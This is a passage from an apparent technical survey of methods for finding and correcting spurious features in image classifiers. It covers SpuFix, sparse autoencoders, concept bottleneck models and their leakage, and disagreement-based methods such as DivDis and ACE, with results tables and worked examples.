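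The Spurious ImageNet data set contains 75 such photographs for each of 100 spurious features. A classifier's score is an AUC, here the probability that it rates a photograph of a real hummingbird as more likely to show a hummingbird than a photograph of a feeder. The researchers kept only photographs that had misled at least two of their four classifiers, so the set does not show how often feeders cause mistakes in general. Training on more data helped but did not solve the problem. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone scored 0.850, while the same architecture scored 0.917 when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which bird feeders have their own class.

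### SpuFix

Since the class score is a sum of contributions, the correction can be a subtraction:

new score = old score − sum over spurious components of max(0, *α*)

SpuFix subtracts the feeder component's contribution from the "hummingbird" score only when that contribution is positive. If a picture scores 9 and the feeder component contributes 4, the new score is 5. The method needs no retraining or further labels, and one set of human verdicts can correct many models. For each additional network, a program finds the direction in that network's embedding that best follows the feeder component across the hummingbird training images, then removes positive contributions along it.

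| Model | ImageNet accuracy, before → after | Spurious ImageNet AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training (used to find the features) | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 81.1% → 81.1% | 0.850 → 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet only | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| BEiT-L, larger ImageNet first | 88.6% → 88.6% | 0.921 → 0.927 |
| ViT-L, CLIP training first | 88.2% → 88.2% | 0.912 → 0.914 |

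SpuFix requires almost no resources, but its gains are small outside the network in which people judged the components. The test also favours the method somewhat, because the researchers used the same components to find most of the test photographs.

### Signals without a location

Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender or race, because neither heatmaps nor exaggerated images can show them.

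Wang and colleagues found a partial way round this. They fitted a new final layer to tell blond from brown hair in CelebA photographs and looked at the most important neurons. Some heatmaps fell on the face instead of the hair, which was suspicious but did not reveal the cue. They then compared the photographs that activated a neuron most with those that activated it least. The people in one set appeared to be of a different race from those in the other, so a model could come to associate brown skin with brown hair. Comparing sets of photographs can reveal a cue that a heatmap can't, if the person looking notices the difference.

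Programs that search for spurious features have trouble with such signals too. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for these features without human verdicts. It splits a layer's responses into about ten concepts per class and checks how each concept would have to change to correct the model's mistakes. It flags a concept if the corrections tend to add it to images of the class that the model missed and remove it from images that the model wrongly put in the class. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background. On CelebA, where gender is the known spurious feature, their average correlation with it was only 0.16. Suppressing the flagged concepts still raised worst-group accuracy, by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The CelebA concepts therefore influenced the model's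 decisions even though they only partly matched gender.

### Does a neuron stand for one thing?

Judging a neuron makes sense only if it responds to one kind of thing. Neuhaus and colleagues doubt that neurons generally do, since 2,048 of them have to serve 1,000 classes. In the network that Singla and Feizi used, the top five neurons for "hummingbird" responded to similar pictures and none revealed the feeder, although it was visible in the components from the same network. Wang and colleagues reported almost twice as many spurious features as Neuhaus and colleagues, but they used a weaker criterion that did not require the feature to trigger the class by itself.

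Since about 2024, many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders for this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of directions:

output ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + constant

For any image or image patch, most of the *z*s are zero. There can be many times more directions than neurons, so unrelated patterns need not share a direction. Researchers treat each direction as a detector for one feature and switch the feature off by setting its *z* to zero.

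*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores how consistently a unit responds to one thing by the similarity of the images that activate it. In a late layer of CLIP, the best ordinary neuron scored 0.01. The best unit scored 0.66 in an autoencoder with as many directions as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 in one 64 times as wide. Typical units may be much less clear. To check the measure, 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on a single concept. The majority's choice matched the measure 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two scores were far apart.

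### People switch off features in a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the largest effort so far to label such features by hand. The researchers annotated 200 features per layer in three vision transformers, about 6,600 in all. In a separate blind test, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated whether they could interpret a sample of features and neurons. Both groups found the features clearer than the neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret and often stood for something abstract, such as the narrow space between two objects.

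They then tried to correct a model in seven of the Spurious ImageNet classes. For one image per class, a program traced which features in each layer contributed most to the prediction. For "freight car", these included graffiti, a container and a wheel. The researchers picked out the spurious feature and switched it off. The average AUC for the seven classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, close to SpuFix's 0.917, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Judging a feature in one image thus helped across the whole class. The test was favourable, though, because earlier work had already identified the spurious features in these classes and the researchers chose images that contained them.

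Choosing features by labels instead of inspection gives more modest results. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, switched off the features that were more active in images with the spurious attribute. In the best layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11% on CelebA, where the task was to recognise gender regardless of blond hair, and from 22.43% to 24.61% on Waterbirds. When they accepted a loss of up to four points in other groups, the figures reached 86.67% and 36.6%. They suggest that a diffuse feature such as a background mixes with others early in the network, which would make it harder to remove later. In deep layers, only 10–15% of the features could strongly steer CLIP's output.

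*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a classifier of aircraft types. Blurring the image regions where selected features were active weakened the prediction more than blurring random regions did. Switching off the features had a much smaller effect and never changed the predicted type. The network probably holds the same evidence in several features, so a person can correctly identify what one feature detects and still change little by removing it.

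People may also have to judge features again for each new autoencoder. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starts and paired each feature with its nearest counterpart in another autoencoder. Li then removed each member of a pair separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair counted as equivalent if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of the pairs passed, and none did when Li shuffled them. If people judge a "graffiti" feature spurious in one autoencoder, removing a feature that looks the same in another may therefore have a different effect.

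### Removing a feature or retraining without it

Deleting a feature doesn't change the rest of the model, which may encode the same information. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested other ways to use people's judgments of features. Six people reviewed the 100 to 200 patch detectors that a classifier called PIP-Net had learned and marked the spurious ones. The researchers then compared three uses of the same judgments: removing the marked detectors, removing them and training further in the ordinary way, and applying their own method, CBDebug.

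CBDebug uses the rejected detectors' responses to estimate how much of the spurious feature each training image contains. It gives more weight to images in which the feature does not go with its usual label, such as waterbirds on land. It also pastes patches of the rejected kind into the more typical images without changing their labels, then retrains the model on the result. The figures are worst-group accuracies. MetaShift is a set of natural photographs with misleading contexts.

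| Use of the verdicts | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Removal | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Removal and ordinary training | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Ordinary training undid most of the benefit of removal, presumably because the spurious feature still helped predict the labels, so the model learned it again. In a second kind of model, with only 10 to 30 concepts, removal lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8% to 13.9%, because the model had relied so heavily on the background that it had little else to classify with. CBDebug raised accuracy on the same measure to 51.9%, though results varied widely between sessions.

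CBDebug uses one judgment per concept for the whole task, so it cannot treat a feature as spurious for one class and core for another. Most of the spurious features in ImageNet would need to be treated this way.

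## Classifying through concepts that people have named

People can also name the features they want before training starts, instead of judging what a network has already learned. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people chose, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design for modern neural networks. Each class has its own weights for the concepts, so a concept can count towards one species and have no weight for another.

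### Two functions and three ways to train them

The model consists of two functions:

concept scores = *g*(image)

class = *f*(concept scores)

In practice *g* is an image network with one output per concept, often a number between 0 and 1. The function *f* is much smaller and can be a single weighted sum for each class. The training images need labels for the class and for every concept, but new images need neither. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the model:

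- Independent: *g* learns to predict people's concept labels, and *f* separately learns to predict the class from those same labels.
- Sequential: *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, including its mistakes.
- Joint: both learn together, with the loss equal to the class error plus *λ* times the concept error. If *λ* is small, *g* can bend the concepts to help predict the class.

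A person can correct a concept score on a new image and see whether the predicted class changes. In an invented example, *f* computes 3 × webbed feet + 2 × flat bill − 2.5 and outputs "waterbird" if the result is positive. The image shows a duck whose feet are in shadow.

| | Webbed feet | Flat bill | Score | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
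| After a person corrects the feet | 1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.91 |

The person only has to recognise webbed feet, not the species. However, the correction applies only to this image and does not change the network's weights, so the network can make the same mistake on the next image of a duck.

### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets. One had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 concepts. The other had 36,369 knee X-rays, labelled with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists had graded the X-ray concepts. Crowdworkers had labelled the birds, and their labels were noisy because one person might call a belly "red" and another might call it "rufous". The researchers took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same labels.

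They also made TravelingBirds, a version of the bird data. In training, each species appeared against its own kind of background, so robins might always be against the sky. They reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The table shows accuracy on birds and the typical error (root mean square) in grading arthritis from 0 to 3.

| Model | Birds | Birds, changed backgrounds | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|---|
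| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 37.3% | 0.441 |
| Independent | 76.0% | 51.8% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 50.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 51.8% | 0.418 |

On X-rays, predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points but made the model much more robust to changed backgrounds. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the model sees it against many backgrounds during training. This protection depends on the data. In Waterbirds, webbed feet would nearly always appear with water, so a detector for webbed feet could learn to detect the water instead.

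To test corrections, a program replaced the network's concept predictions with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts per X-ray lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after the program corrected several groups of concepts. Independently trained models improved most, because their *f* had learned from true concept labels. Corrections slightly increased the error of one joint model with a low *λ*.

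*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports similar gains for a newer design. Simulated corrections raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds. When the researchers shuffled the concept labels, so that corrections went to the wrong concepts, accuracy fell to 81.1% and 53.5%, so the content of the corrections matters. Even the proper corrections made about 10% of the previously correct bird predictions wrong.

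### Corrections by real people

Corrections from real users help less than corrections from a program that has the right answers. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each with a concept model's help. Seven of them changed concept scores, 93 times in total, but only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. The concept scores mostly became more accurate, but participants who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, against 78.0% for the others. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. A second study, in which 104 people played blackjack, also found no significant gain in accuracy from corrections.

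Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran larger experiments. In one, 342 people sorted photographs of two sparrow species, using six concepts that the researchers had confirmed were visible. Accuracy was 73% without help, 79% with the model's answer, 82% when people also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could change them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of help.

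People were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the rest, but they chose when to intervene, so the changes may not have caused the difference. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, slightly higher than with the model's answer alone, though the people who remained may have been more engaged. Participants changed 33% of the wrong concept predictions and 5% of the right ones. In a parallel experiment, 363 people judged possibly fraudulent emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of opinion, and changing concepts did not improve accuracy.

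### Leakage

The design is supposed to guarantee that only the named concepts influence the class. In practice, the scores can carry other information, a problem called leakage. Suppose *g* gives "flat bill" a score of 0.9 for ducks on water and 0.7 for ducks on land. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but *f* can use the difference to detect the background. A spurious feature can then influence the class even though people left it off the list.

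In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found early evidence of this by training models on the knee X-rays, each with a single concept. The concept's true value predicted the arthritis grade with an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so their single score must have contained information beyond the concept. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those from the true values.

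Margeloiu and colleagues also computed saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs. This happened with independent training too, probably partly because all birds of a species had the same concept labels, so anything that identifies the species also predicts its leg colour. They caution that existing saliency methods may not suit these models.

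Training *g* before *f* does not prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained *g* on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct label for both was always "no", so the labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet an *f* trained on *g*'s two scores distinguished them with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The "is a 4" score reflects how much an image resembles a 4, which differs systematically between, say, a 9 and a 0.

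Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the score for tumour grade also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade erases those signs, and the recommendation can change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

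### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to round every concept score to yes or no before *f* receives it. Parisini and colleagues regard an independently trained model of this kind as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture much about the images. Rounding also lowers accuracy when the list of concepts omits something the task needs.

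Other designs let the classifier use more than a single score for each named concept. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers, which raises accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that these richer representations tend to increase leakage. Other models add unnamed outputs for information that the named concepts miss. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on synthetic data with one concept missing, the extra output did not reliably learn that concept, and the named scores still contained information about one another.

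Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by how much more information a predicted concept contains about the class, or about another concept, than the concept's true value does. A low score can also mean that a model bypasses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored almost zero because it predicted the class directly from the image.

Researchers have recently disputed whether leakage matters if corrections still work. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that leakage can be harmless if two conditions hold: the unnamed outputs contain everything relevant that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own score. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proved that corrections can still increase the expected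 error by any amount when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes.

They are especially concerned with partial corrections, since nobody will check hundreds of concepts. Partial corrections can do harm even without leakage. Suppose the formula from the duck example is applied to a gull, which has webbed feet but no flat bill. If the network predicts 0.3 for the feet and 1 for the bill, the two mistakes nearly cancel out, and the score of 0.4 correctly classifies the gull as a waterbird. Correcting only the bill lowers the score to −1.6, which classifies it as a landbird. Correcting both raises the score to 0.5, which makes it a waterbird again.

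Correcting only some of a model's concepts can increase its error. An existing remedy trains the model to do well once all its concepts are correct, but Verghese and colleagues found that this did not reliably prevent the problem. They added a penalty for every step in a series of corrections that raises the error. Training with both made such increases much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

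### When the list is incomplete

Verghese and colleagues also found that corrections did more harm when the list of concepts was less complete. Mahinpei and colleagues had shown how strongly an incomplete list encourages leakage. In their synthetic task, the class depended on three independent concepts, but the model had labels for only two. Predicting the class from the true values of those two gave an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 by encoding the third concept in the scores of the other two.

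A missing concept can also distort how the listed ones relate. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, give the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but a diver who descends gets closer to both. Without the concept of depth, this seems contradictory.

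Two known concepts and a third, unlisted one are "frustrated" if the product of the signs of their three pairwise relationships is negative. The sign is positive if two concepts tend to rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises. The two distances are negatively related to each other, and depth is negatively related to both, so the product is negative.

For a simplified statistical model, the researchers derived the best accuracy that the known concepts allow:

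accuracy = ½ + (1/π) × arctan √(*S* / *N*)

*S* = *T*₁ + 2*T*₂ + *T*₃

*N* is noise plus the part of the signal that the known concepts cannot recover. *T*₁ is the known concepts' own signal, and *T*₃ is the strength of the missing concept's signal that shows through the known concepts. *T*₂ measures whether the missing concept's signal supports the known concepts' signal or works against it, and frustration mainly affects this term. With invented values of *T*₁ = 1, *T*₃ = 0.25 and *N* = 1, accuracy is 81% if *T*₂ is 0.5 and 65% if it is −0.5. If the missing concept is unrelated to the known ones, *T*₂ and *T*₃ are both zero and accuracy is 75%.

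In 600 simulated data sets, frustration lowered the accuracy of concept models and worsened their concept predictions, but it did not make the task harder for an ordinary network. To detect frustration in a real model, the researchers compare the embedding directions that represent the known concepts with those that a sparse autoencoder finds, and give most weight to differences that affect the predicted class.

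They tried this on photographs of gulls and terns. White upperparts tended to occur with a gull-like shape and with solid wings, but solid wings tended not to occur with a gull-like shape. A model trained without the wing concept showed more frustration than one trained with all three concepts. The evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.0488, and the researchers had chosen three concepts they already knew to be frustrated. The method could warn people that their list of concepts is incomplete, but someone would still have to work out what is missing.

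### Concepts from language and vision-language models

Since few data sets come with concept labels, many researchers now obtain them from other models. A language model lists features that help identify each class, and a vision-language model detects which of them appear in each image. Label-free CBM and LaBo use CLIP to score how well an image matches a phrase such as "hooked bill". VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, which draws a box around whatever a phrase describes.

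Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested whether such labels match those that people give. They used the human lists of concepts throughout, so that only the labelling differed. On birds, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO reported were in the human labels, and it found 90% of the concepts in those labels. For CLIP, the figures were 53% and 58%. On celebrity faces, the best model was LLaVA, which answers questions about images, with 69% and 67%. On computer-generated shapes, CLIP's figures were only 32% and 30%.

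The next table shows how well the finished models predicted the class (a bird's species, or a celebrity's gender) and the concepts. Higher is better and 1 is perfect, except for leakage, where 0 is best.

| Source of concept labels | Birds, class | Birds, concepts | Faces, class | Faces, concepts | Faces, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
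| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Label-free CBM predicted bird species almost as well as the model with human labels, although its concepts were far less accurate. On faces, all four machine-labelled models matched or beat the human-labelled one despite having worse concepts. Good class accuracy therefore doesn't show that a score named "hooked bill" detects hooked bills, and a person who corrects that score may be changing something else.

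Debole and colleagues conclude that vision-language models cannot yet replace expert labels. The ones they tested were small and are now old, so current models would probably label better. But better labels would not remove leakage, since even the model with human labels had a lot of leakage on faces. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) instead refines machine-made concepts with a small number of annotations.

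When a language model also writes the list of concepts, some of its suggestions are irrelevant or invisible in a photograph. The original versions of these systems used up to ten thousand concepts and predicted bird species more accurately than they did with the human list of 112. Debole and colleagues suspect that a longer list lets more information through, whether or not the concepts mean anything.

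## Asking a person which of two features was meant

Concept models require someone to list the right features in advance. When two features fit the training labels equally well, a person can show which one was meant with less effort by labelling an image in which the two conflict. It is harder to train a classifier that learns both features and to find such an image.

### The HappyFaces benchmark

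Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a set of pictures the company released in 2022. Each picture shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled training images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD", so a network could learn either to recognise emotions or to read the word. Aligned AI expects an ordinary network to go by the word, which is more prominent. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the developer wanted an emotion classifier or a text reader.

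Aligned AI proposes that the program learn both rules and then ask a person about an image on which the rules differ, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The program keeps the emotion rule if the person says "happy" and the text rule if the person says "sad". This answer determines how to classify every image on which the two rules differ, whereas an ordinary label covers only one image.

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman illustrate the idea with an old story about a tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP on photographs of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days, and it learned to classify by brightness. Their program then produced a second classifier. The two images on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that one detected brightness and the other detected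 tanks. The post gives no technical details, so it is more a demonstration than evidence.

The benchmark tests only whether a program can learn both rules, and no person answers anything. Besides the labelled images, the program gets unlabelled ones that include all four combinations of face and word. It must return one classifier for words and one for expressions, which are tested on equal numbers of each combination. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict. The lower it is, the less there is to learn from. There are two scores:

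- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate
- the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, where 1 is perfect

Aligned AI reported a performance of 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 0.903. The baseline for these figures is 75%, not 50%, because a program that learned only to read the words, and returned that rule twice, would get all the words and half of the expressions right.

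A commenter on the post objected that this is now a problem of clustering (sorting unlabelled data into groups) rather than distribution shift. A program could sort the images into four clusters and use the labelled images to identify "smiling with HAPPY" and "unsmiling with SAD". The two ways of assigning the other two clusters to "happy" and "sad" give the two rules. The commenter did not expect this simple version to win, because the clustering step ignores information in the labelled images.

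The objection seems largely right about the benchmark. The program sees all four combinations before the test, whereas a classifier in use may be given a kind of image that nobody has collected. The proportions of the four combinations do shift, however. Another comment pointed out that competitors could use their own knowledge of the two features to crop the pictures and separate the word from the face. Aligned AI replied that it meant the benchmark as a toy model of a monitoring tool, which engineers would use on top of their knowledge of the product.

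### How DivDis works

Aligned AI compared its own method with DivDis, which Yoonho Lee and colleagues introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis gives one network several heads, usually two. A head is a final layer with its own weights, and all the heads share one embedding. Training and selection go as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used.
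2. Compute each head's prediction error on the labelled images.
3. On the unlabelled images, measure how far one head's answers can be predicted from another's.
4. Adjust the weights to lower both quantities, and repeat until training converges.
5. Rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, and have a person label the top few, usually 16.
6. Keep the head that gets most of these labels right.

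The training loss has three terms:

loss = sum of the heads' prediction errors + *λ*₁ × mutual information + *λ*₂ × imbalance

For two heads, the mutual information is

sum over all pairs of answers (*a*, *b*) of *p*(*a*, *b*) × log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / ( *p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*) ) ]

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled images on which one head predicts *a* and the other predicts *b*, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are the shares on which each head makes its prediction, regardless of the other. The result is zero when the heads' predictions are statistically independent. With more than two heads, the loss sums this quantity over all pairs.

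The table shows this calculation for four invented pairs of heads on HappyFaces. The middle columns give the share of unlabelled images that the heads classify as "happy".

| Pair of heads | Both | Only head 1 | Only head 2 | Neither | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Exact opposites | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Text and emotion, mix rate 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
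| Text and emotion, mix rate 10% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.37 |

The second row shows why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement. If one head always gives the opposite answer to the other, the two disagree completely but rely on the same feature.

The imbalance term compares each head's overall share of "happy" and "sad" answers with an expected share, normally that of the training labels. Without it, a head could reduce the mutual information to zero by giving every unlabelled image the same answer.

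### Why a few labels are enough

Choosing between two rules a classifier has already learned takes much less information than learning one. In a task with two classes, when the two heads disagree about an image, exactly one is right. If one head follows the intended rule perfectly, a single correct label for such an image is enough to identify that head. One label was enough on artificial images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck.

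Real heads make mistakes, so a few more labels help. Suppose the better head classifies 80% of the disputed images correctly. One label would then select the wrong head 20% of the time, but 16 labels would do so only about 0.4% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and ties are broken at random. Lee and colleagues derive a bound on the number of labels that depends only on the number of heads and how far the best head is ahead of the second best, not on the size of the network.

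Labelling random images also works but wastes effort. At a mix rate of 10%, two perfect rules agree on nine images out of ten, and labels for those images don't help to choose between them. A third option is to compare the heads' Grad-CAM maps, which requires no new labels. In the digit-and-photograph task, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the photograph, so a person could choose between the heads by looking at the maps for one training image.

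### Results

For the main test, Lee and colleagues removed the 240 exceptions from the Waterbirds training set and used the validation images, without labels, as the unlabelled set. Two networks trained independently had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Choosing the better of the two with DivDis's selection step gave 36.0%, and full DivDis gave 82.4%. Selection alone barely helped because both independently trained networks had learned to rely on the background.

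DivDis with four labels also did better than either adding 128 labelled images from the new setting to the training set or using them to retrain the last layer.

On the original Waterbirds data, DivDis reached 85.6% and Just Train Twice 86.7% when settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. When they were chosen by average accuracy, DivDis fell to 81.0% and Just Train Twice to 62.5%. DivDis did poorly on the CelebA faces, reaching 55.0% with either way of choosing settings. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% there when settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy and 40.6% when they were chosen by average accuracy. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue images from a hospital not in the training set, DivDis was 90.4% accurate, and the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images reached 86.7%.

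### How often the features must conflict

The Waterbirds test suited DivDis unusually well. In the validation images, half of the birds of each kind are on each background, so the mix rate is 50%. At that rate, the intended pair of rules has a mutual information of zero, as the invented example shows. At a mix rate of 10%, the same pair gets a penalty of 0.37, and training pushes the heads away from it.

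*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a related method, D-BAT, that takes the opposite approach. It trains separate networks one after another and rewards each new one for contradicting the earlier ones on every unlabelled image. This is ideal only if the two features conflict in all of those images.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) confirmed both preferences by varying the unlabelled images. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best mix rate, and tuning the strength of the penalty or adding heads did not make up for the loss. This is a serious practical limitation, because finding the mix rate of unlabelled images requires labelling some of them.

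Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), some of them from Aligned AI, tried to remove the dependence in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method, ACE, trains the heads to disagree only on the images where they already disagree most. If the user sets a minimum mix rate of 10%, for example, ACE takes 100 unlabelled images and picks the five most likely to be labelled "happy" by head 1 and "sad" by head 2, and the five most likely to be labelled the reverse. It trains the heads as if those labels were correct and leaves the other 90 images alone. The minimum rises from zero during training, so the heads begin with their clearest disagreements.

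On six data sets in which the two features always agreed in training, ACE with an assumed minimum mix rate of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. ACE with a minimum of 50% did best at true rates of 50% and above, but did poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many minimums and keeping the highest one that does not sharply raise the loss on held-out images. They admit that their threshold for a sharp rise is somewhat arbitrary.

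The researchers also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds data, which has 240 exceptions. They used test labels to decide which head to count as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
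| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE with the higher minimum separated the two features much more cleanly than DivDis, but its lead in worst-group accuracy is within the variation between runs. DivDis's 67.7% is well below the 81.0% and 85.6% that Lee and colleagues reported. Daniels and colleagues chose all settings without labels from the new setting, so their figure may be closer to what a user could expect.

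### When neither head is the intended rule

Benoit and colleagues point out that the selection step cannot choose a rule that no head has learned. If one HappyFaces head had learned to classify by the word and the other by the photograph's brightness, the answer "happy" would select whichever head happened to be right about that image. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads can satisfy the training objective by disagreeing over unrelated features.

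The failure can be hard to notice. When two heads differ on every image in a labelled sample, one of them always gets at least half right. Even if both are only guessing, one will get 11 or more out of 16 right about 21% of the time. A sample large enough to choose between a good head and a bad one is therefore too small to show reliably that the chosen head is any good.

This happened in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments. They joined four small pictures into one image: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of an object. In the training data, each of the four predicted the label perfectly. With four heads, the best head for the handwritten digit was 99.4% accurate, but the best head for the photograph was only 53.4% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, and a network trained specifically to classify the photograph reached 68.7%. Anyone who meant the photograph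 would therefore have had no usable head to choose.

Adding heads helps only up to a point. In the four-picture task, going from two heads to four raised the accuracy for the house number from 66.5% to 75.1%. On Waterbirds without exceptions, Benoit and colleagues found no benefit when they used a network that was not the best choice for the task, as DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. They also proved that nearly twice as many rules as there are test images can each differ from all the others on at least half of those images while none does better than guessing, so disagreement alone doesn't lead to the features people have in mind.

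The outcome depends on which features the network learns easily, and this depends on its architecture and earlier training. In Benoit and colleagues' tests, the second-best pretrained network scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. No network was best on both of their data sets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would do well.

### Letting the classifier pick the images to label

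DivDis asks people for input only after training. In active learning, an older approach, the program asks for labels during training and adds them to the training set. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this can resolve the same kind of ambiguity.

They fine-tuned a pretrained network on a small set of labelled images, used it to classify a large unlabelled pool, and obtained labels for the images it was least confident about. They then retrained the network and repeated the process. Confidence here is the probability the network assigns to an image's most likely class, so selecting images doesn't require background labels.

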